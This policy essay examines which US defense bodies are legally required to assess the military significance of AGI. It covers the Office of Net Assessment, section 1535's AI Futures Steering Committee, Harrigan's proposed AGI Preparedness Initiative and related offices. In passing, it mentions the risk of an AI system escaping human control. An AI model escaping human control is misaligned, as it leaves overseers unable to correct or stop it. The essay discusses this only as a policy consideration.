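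An office with a broad duty can ignore AGI, and nobody could then say that it had failed, which is the reason for requiring that a duty mention AGI or something like it. Discussion at the ONA's 2009 workshops, for example, returned to precision strike, which the office's staff already understood well. A broad duty can still be enough when the person who holds it is curious. As far as anyone has shown, no law told Marshall to study precision weapons or China, and he studied both.

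Independence can also leave analysts a year behind the people who run AI programs, who see new models early and know which ones work. It is probably best to give independent analysts the programs' data without giving them a stake in the programs' success.

### The office Congress told the secretary to keep

In January 2014, weeks after Hagel moved Marshall's office, Senators Mark Warner, John Cornyn and Tim Kaine introduced a bill to protect it. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014) would have written the office into permanent law, given it a separate line in the budget, and had its head report directly to the secretary.

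Much of the bill reappeared in section 904 of the authorization act for fiscal year 2015. Congress ordered the secretary to "establish and maintain an independent organization" for net assessments, which must compare the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities and potential with those of other countries. Its head reports to the secretary "without intervening authority" and can give him an opinion without anyone else's approval. The law overruled Hagel's arrangement, and it may help explain why Ashton Carter was approving the office's studies himself in 2016.

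Congress left out the separate budget line and set no minimum number of staff or deadline for any assessment, so a secretary could arguably comply by keeping one independent analyst with direct access to him.

Hegseth's order of March 2025 is hard to reconcile with section 904. He could argue that Congress required an organisation but not that particular one, and that he had asked for a plan to rebuild it. But Congress told the secretary to maintain an office as well as establish one, and the Washington Post did not report that the office had been restored until more than seven months after the order. If a smaller office now exists, its lower rank does not necessarily break the law, but having its head report to Hegseth through another official would. If no such office exists, Hegseth is not complying with section 904, unless Congress has repealed it.

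The office's charter, Directive 5111.11, is probably still formally in force. A commercial catalogue of standards lists the Department of Defense's April 2020 version as active, but this is weak evidence, because the catalogue may list it as active only because no newer version has replaced it. The department's historians report that Hegseth abolished the director's post, so the directive has a practical effect only if the restored office works under it.

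If the charter no longer has any practical effect, the 2009 version shows what the department lost. In it, the Department of Defense defined net assessment as a comparison of the "military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern the relative military capability of nations, which is broad enough to cover AGI. The director was also the secretary's main point of contact for assessments made jointly with the intelligence agencies, and had to maintain a library of past intelligence and data on American forces. He also had to perform any other duties the secretary gave him, so the secretary could have ordered him to answer a question about AGI.

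The director could obtain the reports and information he needed for his work, but the charter gave him no power to make a company show him an unreleased model. Marshall's analysts could learn a great deal about American bombers because the Air Force owned the planes, but an assessor of AGI would depend on the goodwill of firms such as Anthropic, whose relations with the Pentagon have been poor.

The charter's wording may also have become weaker. The 2009 version said the director "shall" develop net assessments, and Grassley complained that the 2020 version had dropped "shall" from a similar phrase. Section 904 still requires the secretary to keep an office for net assessment, but it does not require the office to finish an assessment by any date.

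### An annual assessment that looks five years ahead

A second statutory duty, in the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section (10 U.S.C. § 113), requires the secretary to send Congress a "comprehensive net assessment" with the budget every year. The assessment must compare the forces of the United States and its allies with those of potential adversaries and identify American deficiencies. The secretary must also explain how the department could expand its forces at short notice if a threat grew, which would be useful to know if a rival suddenly made a large advance in AI.

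The main limitation is the period the assessment covers. An assessment sent in early 2027 would examine trends from 2022 to 2026 and project them over the budget plan for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. If AGI arrived in November 2032, it would fall just outside the plan. If it arrived in 2029 and took five years to change the military balance, the assessment could cover its arrival but miss most of what followed. The assessment must also reflect the programs in the current budget, which do not include AGI in a company's data centre.

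The requirement was still in the code in September 2025, but it may no longer be in force, because one of the general acts that end old reports may have cancelled it without removing the words. Under the 2009 charter, the ONA's director was to advise on "any net assessment portion" of the secretary's annual report, which suggests that the department did not assume there would be one. Congress should be able to prove regular compliance easily, because the secretary must send an unclassified version as well as a classified one.

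This provision may also be the basis for Grassley's claim that the ONA existed to produce an annual net assessment. If so, he was mistaken, because the duty belongs to the secretary, who may use any part of the department to carry it out. Hegseth could give the job to a rebuilt ONA, or to Emil Michael, who would then be assessing the results of his own programs.

### Strategy, budgets and intelligence

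The Under Secretary for Policy reports directly to the secretary under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5111.01* (2020), and the policy staff normally lead the drafting of the national defense strategy. The secretary must produce this strategy every four years, and it must describe the "most critical and enduring threats" to the country. In the years between, he must tell Congress each February whether changed assumptions call for a revision. That would be a good occasion to reconsider AGI, if the strategy had made an assumption about it. But the policy staff would be judging whether their own strategy had gone wrong. Marshall stayed out of writing policy for much the same reason.

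The office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) descends from the systems analysts of McNamara's Pentagon. Under the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title, its director gives independent advice and can take it directly to the secretary without anyone's approval. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5105.84* (2020), the director's charter, rests on this law, so a secretary cannot remove that access by rewriting the charter. The law protects CAPE's independence very well, but assessing the long-range military significance of AI is not CAPE's job. Suppose the Navy asks for $10 billion to make its submarines quieter, because AI may soon help China find them. CAPE can check the price and ask whether decoys would be cheaper, but it would have to rely on someone else's estimate of how likely AI is to find the submarines.

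The Joint Staff supports the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 required the chairman to perform his own net assessments, and under the ONA's 2009 charter, its director was to advise on them. These assessments cover both American forces and their potential adversaries, and the chairman can speak directly to the secretary. But his staff also have to prepare for wars that could start this year, and most of the officers move on after two or three years. Hegseth's AI strategy gave the Joint Staff a role in tracking new concepts for using AI, but only in the American services.

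The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies foreign armed forces. It could examine what Chinese generals expect from AGI, or how well their command networks would withstand an attack, and an assessor would badly need both. However, it faces the same limit as the CIA analysts of 1977, who were wary of judging American options. It also answers to more than one authority. The Department of Defense's *Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA)* (2008), then its charter, required its duties to be consistent with policy from both the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon. A June 2026 draft amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have had the CDAO set up a group to follow China's progress towards AGI. Its sponsor presumably thought the intelligence agencies were not already doing this well enough.

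DARPA, the research agency that helped develop robotic weapons, was founded in 1958 in response to Sputnik. It looks much further ahead than most of the Pentagon, but its job is to create new technology, and it funds a good deal of AI research. It also comes under Michael. His duty to advise Hegseth on the technology competition is close to a net assessment on paper, but he would be reporting on his own programs.

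The U.S. Code also requires a defense research strategy to identify ways to inform senior leaders about the potential impacts of emerging technologies. This provision does not require anyone to assess those impacts.

The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board were created to bring in advice from scientists, executives and other outsiders. Their studies generally begin when a senior official asks for one. The Science Board's estimate of how much guided bombs had improved on unguided ones shows what such a group can do with a clear question and some data. A secretary could ask a board about AGI and perhaps have an answer within a year. But the members might work for companies that sell AI, and their duty would end with the final report.

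### How the duties compare

In the table, "yes" means the body's duty meets the test, and "allowed" means a willing official could meet the test without new authority. The entries are based on what each body has to do, though its staff may do more on their own initiative.

| Duty or body | Covers AGI | Compares both sides | Asks about the outcome | Looks past five years | Independent of AI programs | Reaches the secretary directly |
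|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assessment office (section 904 and Directive 5111.11) | Allowed | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Annual net assessment (section 113) | Allowed | Yes | Partly | No | Depends on who writes it | Yes |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Allowed | Partly | Partly | Allowed | Mostly | Yes |
| CAPE | No | Partly | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Joint Staff | Allowed | Yes | Partly | Allowed | Mostly | Yes |
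| DIA | Allowed | No | No | Allowed | Mostly | Usually not |
| DARPA | Allowed | No | No | Allowed | No | No |
| Science and Innovation Boards | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | Mostly | Depends on the request |

None of these bodies has to study AGI. The net assessment office is the only one in the table that may not exist, but it comes closest to a full mandate. Its director could choose to study AGI and pass all six tests without any change in the law.

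Even if each office supplies its own part of the answer, someone has to combine the parts, and under the 2009 charter this was largely the ONA director's job. Suppose the DIA reports that a Chinese laboratory is 18 months from AGI, Michael's staff believe that an American company is 12 months away, and CAPE estimates that better decoys for the submarine fleet would cost $5 billion. All three could be right, and the secretary still wouldn't know whether a six-month lead matters.

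Congress has since given the AI Futures Steering Committee a duty that comes closer to covering AGI itself. The committee must assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, according to AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a broader job than any of these bodies. In his 4 October 2026 post announcing it, he assigned it to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It will also handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

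The force also has a more specific assignment. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, says the force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The force should also look at how officials learn about hacks and other incidents involving AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027.

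The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hegseth is not in that chain, so the task force is not a defense body. Clayton heads the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names three other leaders: Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Michael can bring the Pentagon's views to the group and take its decisions back to the Pentagon, but his membership doesn't require anyone there to assess AGI.

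The force could still take up the question. A review of AI's risks and opportunities might reasonably cover a war with China, and Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies what Beijing is doing. But four months is a short time for a review that also includes consumer protection and incident reporting.

Clayton also seems to have a view already. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Reuters as quoted by STL.News. He may be right, but the United States might lose little by coming second if AGI spreads within months and nuclear deterrence holds. An assessor would want to examine that possibility before advising a president to race.

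### The British office

The full name of Britain's version of the ONA is the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, after the cabinet minister who runs the defence ministry. "Challenge" means testing the ministry's own thinking, with methods such as war games and red teams. The Pentagon's office did this too, but Britain included the task in the office's name, which makes it a little harder for officials to object when the office disagrees with them.

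On paper, the British office would do about as well on the six tests as the American one. It compares both sides, has no AI programs of its own to defend, and exists to advise the minister. It could study AGI but does not have to. Its legal footing is weaker because Ben Wallace, who left office in August 2023, created it as a minister, and no act of Parliament requires his successors to keep it. Its current standing is uncertain, and so is whether it has done any work on AGI. Published papers would be a poor guide to its work, because candid advice about a country's weaknesses is usually secret.

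Britain would also need a different assessment. It is unlikely to build AGI before the United States or China, so its ministers need to know what happens to a middle-sized nuclear power when someone else does. Britain has four missile submarines and normally relies on having at least one at sea. If only one is at sea, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of sinking it has the same chance of leaving Britain with no missile submarine at sea.

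## The AI Futures Steering Committee and the proposals to go further

Much of the law behind the AI Futures Steering Committee comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025. It would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior defense officials. The House had its own provision for an AGI committee. By the time negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise in early December, the committee had its present name. The act became law on 18 December.

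### From AGI to "AI futures"

The compromise text contains no explanation for the new name. The negotiators may have wanted a broader subject, or just a title without a disputed term.

They also dropped Rounds's definition of AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The term still appears in four of the committee's six duties, but Congress no longer defines it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the compromise, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task.

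Suppose a company releases a model that does most office work as well as an average employee but can't plan a laboratory experiment. It might count as AGI under Rounds's definition but would not under IBM's. The committee can pick either definition, so it could announce that AGI has arrived or that it is far off based on the same facts.

Another change matters more. Rounds wanted the committee to analyse the "military applications and implications" of AGI for the department, but section 1535 instead requires it to analyse the "potential operational effects" of putting advanced or general-purpose AI into the department's own networks and systems. If China used AGI to find American submarines, that would be a military implication of AGI, but not an effect of putting AI into the Pentagon's own networks. The committee could still consider it as a threat, under a different duty.

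| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The current path towards AGI | Forecasts over several time horizons, including for AGI |
| Rivals | Their progress towards AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| American forces | Military applications and implications of AGI | Effects of putting advanced AI into the department's systems |
| Adoption | Includes loans, purchase commitments and partnerships with companies | Includes human override and safeguards against misuse |
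| Meetings | No schedule | At least once every three months |

Some of the changes help a long-range assessor. A forecast over several time horizons is more useful than a description of the current path, and regular meetings make busy officials a little less likely to forget the committee. The members, the deadline for the report and the committee's end date stayed the same.

### Thirteen officials and six duties

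The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together. Congress named eleven other members by post, according to the law as reproduced by AGORA. They are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the head of the CDAO. The secretary of defense can add representatives of the military departments, innovation centers and any other part of the Pentagon.

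The committee's members can move money and forces, so a conclusion they agreed on would probably have some effect. But Congress did not name the Under Secretary for Policy or a director of net assessment as members. Hegseth could add both. Without them, the committee might have plenty of expertise on weapons and budgets but much less on what Chinese leaders would do if they thought they were losing.

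Several members also have programs to protect. Emil Michael runs much of the department's AI research and supervises another member, the CDAO's head. A Navy admiral who has to judge whether AGI will make aircraft carriers obsolete belongs to the service that has spent decades building them. Even honest members may agree on a report that embarrasses none of them.

The committee has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach AGI.
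2. Analyse where AI and related technologies are likely to go, including those that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect operations, training, resources and future commanders.
5. Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with safeguards for human decisions, measurable goals, and broad estimates of the money, people and infrastructure required.
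6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to counter it.

The second duty extends beyond today's chatbots to "world models", which predict how an environment will change, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure in hardware. A committee that studied everything on the list would be less likely to miss AGI if it came from an unexpected approach.

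The first duty concerns systems more advanced than "existing" ones, but it is unclear what date "existing" refers to. If it means December 2025, when the act became law, some models released since then already qualify, and the committee could spend its time on commercial models that the CDAO is already trying to adopt. If it means the date the committee meets, the threshold will rise as more advanced models are released.

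The deputy secretary must send Congress an unclassified report by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish all of it except any classified annex. The annex would presumably hold anything about the survival of American submarines. Publishing the rest improves on the ONA's practice, because outsiders will be able to check at least some of the reasoning.

If Hegseth formed the committee on the last permitted day, 1 April 2026, it would have ten months to produce its report, and the law would require it to meet only three times before the deadline. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so other offices would have to do most of the work between meetings.

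The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027. If its members forecast that AGI will arrive in 2031, the committee will have been gone for more than three years before anyone can check the forecast. Andrew Marshall, by contrast, could return to a question for decades, and he sometimes took years to change his mind.

### Two readings of the duties

Congress has arguably assigned the committee the task of assessing whether AGI would be decisive. Officials can't plan a defense against a rival's AGI without judging how much harm it could do, and the greatest harm would be an advantage the United States could not offset. The committee must also study when AGI might arrive and whether adversaries are trying to build it. On this reading, a report that ignored whether AGI could enable China to win a war would omit the most important part of the threat.

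But the members could perform all six duties without considering it. For example, they could report that Chinese laboratories may reach AGI between 2030 and 2036, and that China would probably use it for cyberattacks and drone swarms. They could recommend hardening American networks, training officers to override AI systems, and spending $3 billion more on computing, and add a policy on testing future models and a plan for adopting them. That would cover every item Congress listed, but the secretary still wouldn't know how long a lead in AGI would last or whether American nuclear forces would survive.

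He also wouldn't know how China would respond if the United States built AGI first. The sixth duty covers only what adversaries might do with AGI. None of the duties requires the committee to assess whether an American lead would frighten China into attacking, although this could be the most dangerous result of building AGI first.

The narrower reading fits the law's history better, since Congress could have used Rounds's phrase about military implications but chose more limited wording, though the broader reading fits the law's apparent purpose. A court is unlikely to choose between them, so in practice the committee's two leaders will decide how broadly to interpret the mandate. On the six tests for a full mandate, the committee clearly covers AGI and has access to the secretary through his deputy. It can choose to look more than five years ahead and to compare both sides. It fails the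 independence test, and nobody has told it to judge how a war or a long rivalry would turn out.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to make the committee's assignment more specific in a letter to Hegseth on 3 March 2026. In the letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks reminded Hegseth that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before. He suggested that the committee study how well the United States can estimate the gap between the two countries' best models, what Chinese officials believe about AGI, and whether American agencies could detect a secret data centre by its power use, cooling or chip purchases. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development.

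Banks's most relevant question was whether AI that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly could let one side "achieve an enduring AI lead over the other". He also asked how the United States would know if China were close. These questions address decisiveness more directly than anything in section 1535, but a lasting lead in AI might not become a lasting military advantage. To find out, the committee would have to examine how the lead would affect weapons and training, and what countermeasures the rival could take.

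Banks requested a briefing for Senate staff within 60 days. The committee doesn't have to adopt his questions, but officials have some reason to take them seriously because he votes on their legislation.

### Has the committee met?

It is unclear whether Hegseth formed the committee by the April deadline. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called it "nascent" in March, which could describe a committee that officials were organising or one that existed only in the statute. By mid-October 2026, no public report of its formation, meetings or findings had appeared. The absence of findings is unremarkable because the committee's report is not due until January 2027. It is more worrying that there is no sign the committee exists, though the Pentagon has many internal committees and doesn't announce every meeting.

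Two of the steering committee's named members gave evidence to Congress in May 2026. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee on 14 May, describes the CDAO's work but does not mention AGI or the steering committee. Michael appeared before a Senate subcommittee five days later. Neither he nor the senators mentioned AGI or the steering committee in the spoken testimony, according to the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

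This silence is weak evidence. Suppose someone thought before the hearings that there was a 60 percent chance the committee existed. If it did, there might be an 80 percent chance that neither man would mention it, since both had budgets and a war with Iran to discuss. If it did not exist, the chance might be 95 percent. The probability that it existed, given their silence, is then

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 56%.

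The numbers are invented, but other reasonable ones would also produce only a small change.

When Michael testified, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said China was about six to twelve months behind the United States in AI and asked him what would happen if it got ahead. Michael said Chinese developers were copying American models cheaply and removing their safeguards, so China could use them to help make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. He added that Beijing could order its companies to design weapons and would use AI more aggressively for spying.

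These dangers are plausible, but Michael did not explain how much a lead of six to twelve months would matter in a war or how long its effects would last. He said the United States might be able to extend the lead, and that a recent Commerce Department evaluation had found it growing by a few months. A short public hearing is a poor place for a full assessment, and Slotkin mentioned an earlier classified briefing on the AI race with China, so officials may have given senators a better answer in private.

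The committee may also have competition from the president's Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Hegseth, like Michael, belongs to the task force. Its report is due at about the same time as the committee's, perhaps one day later. Its reported subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and risks to banks, farms and the water supply. The two overworked staffs might sensibly share material, but if the department treated the White House report as a substitute for the committee's, the committee's duties concerning AGI and foreign armed forces could easily go unfulfilled.

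### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much larger effort in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have rewritten section 238, the CDAO's legal basis, to require the office to prepare the department for AGI as well as help it adopt AI. It would have set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study AGI's implications for national security, analyse competition with China over AGI, and develop countermeasures against enemy AI.

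Harrigan defined AGI more strictly than Rounds did, as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattacks, persuasion, research and self-improvement. He also wanted the CDAO to divide AGI into tiers. One tier might be a system that can find unknown flaws in military networks, and a higher one a system that can design its own successor. Intelligence agencies would then know what to look for, and officials could stop arguing about whether a particular model was "really" AGI.

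The CDAO would have held war games about how AGI could cause a crisis, disrupt existing military plans or give the United States an opportunity. It would then have written response plans that covered AI companies and the owners of large computer clusters. Within a year, it would also have had to produce a plan for adding its findings to the armed forces' contingency plans. This step is important because a war game has little value if nobody changes a plan afterwards.

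A separate analytical cell would have tracked China's progress continuously. Its staff would have had access to classified intelligence and kept a database of Chinese military AI programs, including their key people, suppliers and likely timelines. They would have produced a classified assessment of adversaries' military AI at least once a year. They would also have judged whether American export controls were slowing China down.

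Harrigan asked for a study of whether the Pentagon should lead its own secure project to build AGI, but did not propose starting one. The study would have covered the project's size, location, chain of command, protection against spies and effect on other countries. The Pentagon may still acquire some of the equipment such a project would need. Stanley told the House that the department was planning national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts to train very large models on classified data.

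At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would have needed a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would also have spent periods of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories. These placements would help them learn about unreleased models, but would also give them a reason to stay on good terms with firms that might later employ them.

The amendment comes closer to a full mandate than section 1535. It has no end date, defines AGI, and would require someone to analyse the competition itself. A war game about American military plans could test whether missile submarines would survive an enemy with AGI. Harrigan did not explicitly ask whether AGI would decide a war or a long rivalry, but an official would find it hard to carry out all these duties without addressing that question.

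The June text shows only what Harrigan submitted. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, the House must then adopt them, and negotiators from both chambers can still remove them from the final authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The amendment imposes a duty on the SIO, formerly the CDAO, only if it survived all of these steps.

### Preparation or distraction

Advocates of preparing for AGI argue that the government will have too little time if it waits for proof. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall, a former Pentagon official, suggests that perhaps only 1,000 days remain before the decisive choices. He thinks AGI programs will be harder to detect than nuclear ones, because they need computers, electricity and experts instead of enrichment plants that leave radiological traces. He wants early warning of foreign programs, classified tests of the most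 capable models, and plans in case American laboratories are attacked.

Beall's best argument is that countries may be tempted to attack if they believe that reaching AGI second would leave them at a permanent disadvantage. That danger exists even if the belief is false. Stanley's testimony makes the danger to data centres less hypothetical, since he reported that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and Stanley did not suggest that it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

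Beall is less convincing when he treats it as settled that AGI would be decisive. He compares a failure to prepare with the failures of imagination before Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials could make the same comparison for almost any danger that has not happened yet, so it doesn't help them decide how much to spend on this one. He also considers a treaty with China and even nationalising AGI development. Such measures might be sensible if AGI would be decisive but very costly if it would not, which is a reason to test that premise first.

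Jim Mitre, who helped set up the CDAO before he joined RAND, makes a more cautious case. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says he doesn't know whether or when AGI will come, but worries that the government is not ready for it. He thinks technologists who raise the alarm often know little about national security, while many national security officials don't know where the technology is going. A committee or an analytical cell could bring the two groups together.

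Mitre also warns against solving one problem in a way that worsens another. For example, a huge government project to build AGI might keep the United States ahead, but it could also prompt China to race. A moratorium might reduce the chance that a system escapes human control, but it could let China overtake the United States. Harrigan's study of a Pentagon-led project would therefore need to estimate how China would respond as well as how much the buildings would cost.

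The obvious objection to the committee is that the armed forces have more immediate problems. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* asks whether the committee would divert attention from practical AI that matters now. Horowitz, in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, complains that the department, like many large organisations, has impressive AI trials that never spread to the rest of the organisation. He was writing about adoption and wasn't arguing against the committee, but this is the kind of problem its critics would want senior officials to fix first.

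Against the committee itself, the objection is weak. If all thirteen named members attended a two-hour meeting every three months from April 2026 to December 2027, they would spend

13 × 7 × 2 = 182 hours

in meetings altogether. Their staffs would spend much more time preparing, but a department of about three million people can afford that.

The objection is stronger against Harrigan's amendment. The CDAO would have had to hold war games, develop countermeasures, design a course on AI for every general and admiral, write annual reports and recruit scarce experts. Its Responsible AI Division was already short of staff. The amendment included special hiring authority, which might have helped, but the AGI initiative could also have taken people from the office's existing work on testing and safety.

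Some of the work would be useful now. Better protecting the files that contain an advanced model would help whether or not the model counts as AGI. Michael told senators that Anthropic's Mythos was the first "cyber weapon model" and that officials would be worrying about biological and chemical models the following year. If he is right, some of the planning that seems meant for a distant technology will be needed in 2027.

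### An adoption office as judge

The dispute over where to put this work is harder to resolve. The CDAO has data, technical staff and contacts with AI companies that an independent office would need years to build up. But its head would be assessing the technology he is supposed to promote.

Stanley's statement to the House illustrates the problem. He said the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting time from days to seconds. Elsewhere he said the time to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, though he may have meant a different part of the process. He concluded that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

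An independent assessor would have asked how many of the 13,000 targets the forces would have struck without the software, how often the software was wrong, and how much the strikes weakened Iran. They would also have asked whether it would work as well against China, which could jam communications and attack the satellites that carry the data. Stanley was defending a budget and could not be expected to volunteer the case against his programs, which is a good reason to give that job to somebody else.

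He also told the House that American forces excel at adopting and fielding technology, and that adversaries can win only by controlling "the means of AI production". China might instead adopt AI faster, build more drones or target American satellites. An assessor would have to compare these strategies before ruling them out.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that in September 2026 Stanley described calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Some of the people he was answering wanted an international agreement, which would not be unilateral. If an AGI cell in his office later concluded that a slowdown by both countries would make the United States safer, its analysts would have to tell him that he had publicly rejected something close to the right policy. Their paper would then go to Michael, whose research programs depend on continued progress.

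Harrigan tried to limit this problem with regular reports to Congress and a review of the CDAO's own deficiencies. Both would help, but the secretary would submit the reports, so officials with an interest in the programs could still edit them first. It might be better to put the analysts in a net assessment office and give them a legal right to the SIO's data and test results.

### The risk of inflating the threat

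Moving the analysts would not remove every bias. A cell that exists to watch China's pursuit of AGI has an incentive to find that China is pursuing it, because Congress might close the cell if it reported little activity for five years. In its war games in the 1990s, the ONA overrated rivals' precision weapons even though it had no such cell to protect.

Even careful analysts can produce too many alarms when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose China has 200 large data centres and one contains a secret AGI project. The analysts have a method, based on power use and purchases of chips, that would flag the secret project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary data centre 5 percent of the time. On average, they would flag about

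0.9 + 199 × 0.05 ≈ 10.9

sites, and only about 8 percent of the flagged sites would be the real one. A president who heard that a reliable method had identified a Chinese AGI site might think the probability was 90 percent. If the president was considering sabotage, that mistake could start a war over a data centre that processes online shopping orders.

The analysts can reduce the danger by checking flagged sites against an independent source, such as intercepted messages or a human informant. They can also state how often their method has been wrong. Neither would help much if the real project were in a building nobody had thought to examine.

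Refusing to assess Chinese AGI would be worse, because officials would still form opinions about it from company executives, news stories and whoever they spoke to last. The assessors should therefore have to publish their errors, at least inside the government. Harrigan's amendment would have required measurable benchmarks for each of the CDAO's duties, but an office could meet those by counting war games and trained officers. It would be more useful to record each forecast with a probability and a date, and to send Congress the results even when they embarrass the forecasters.
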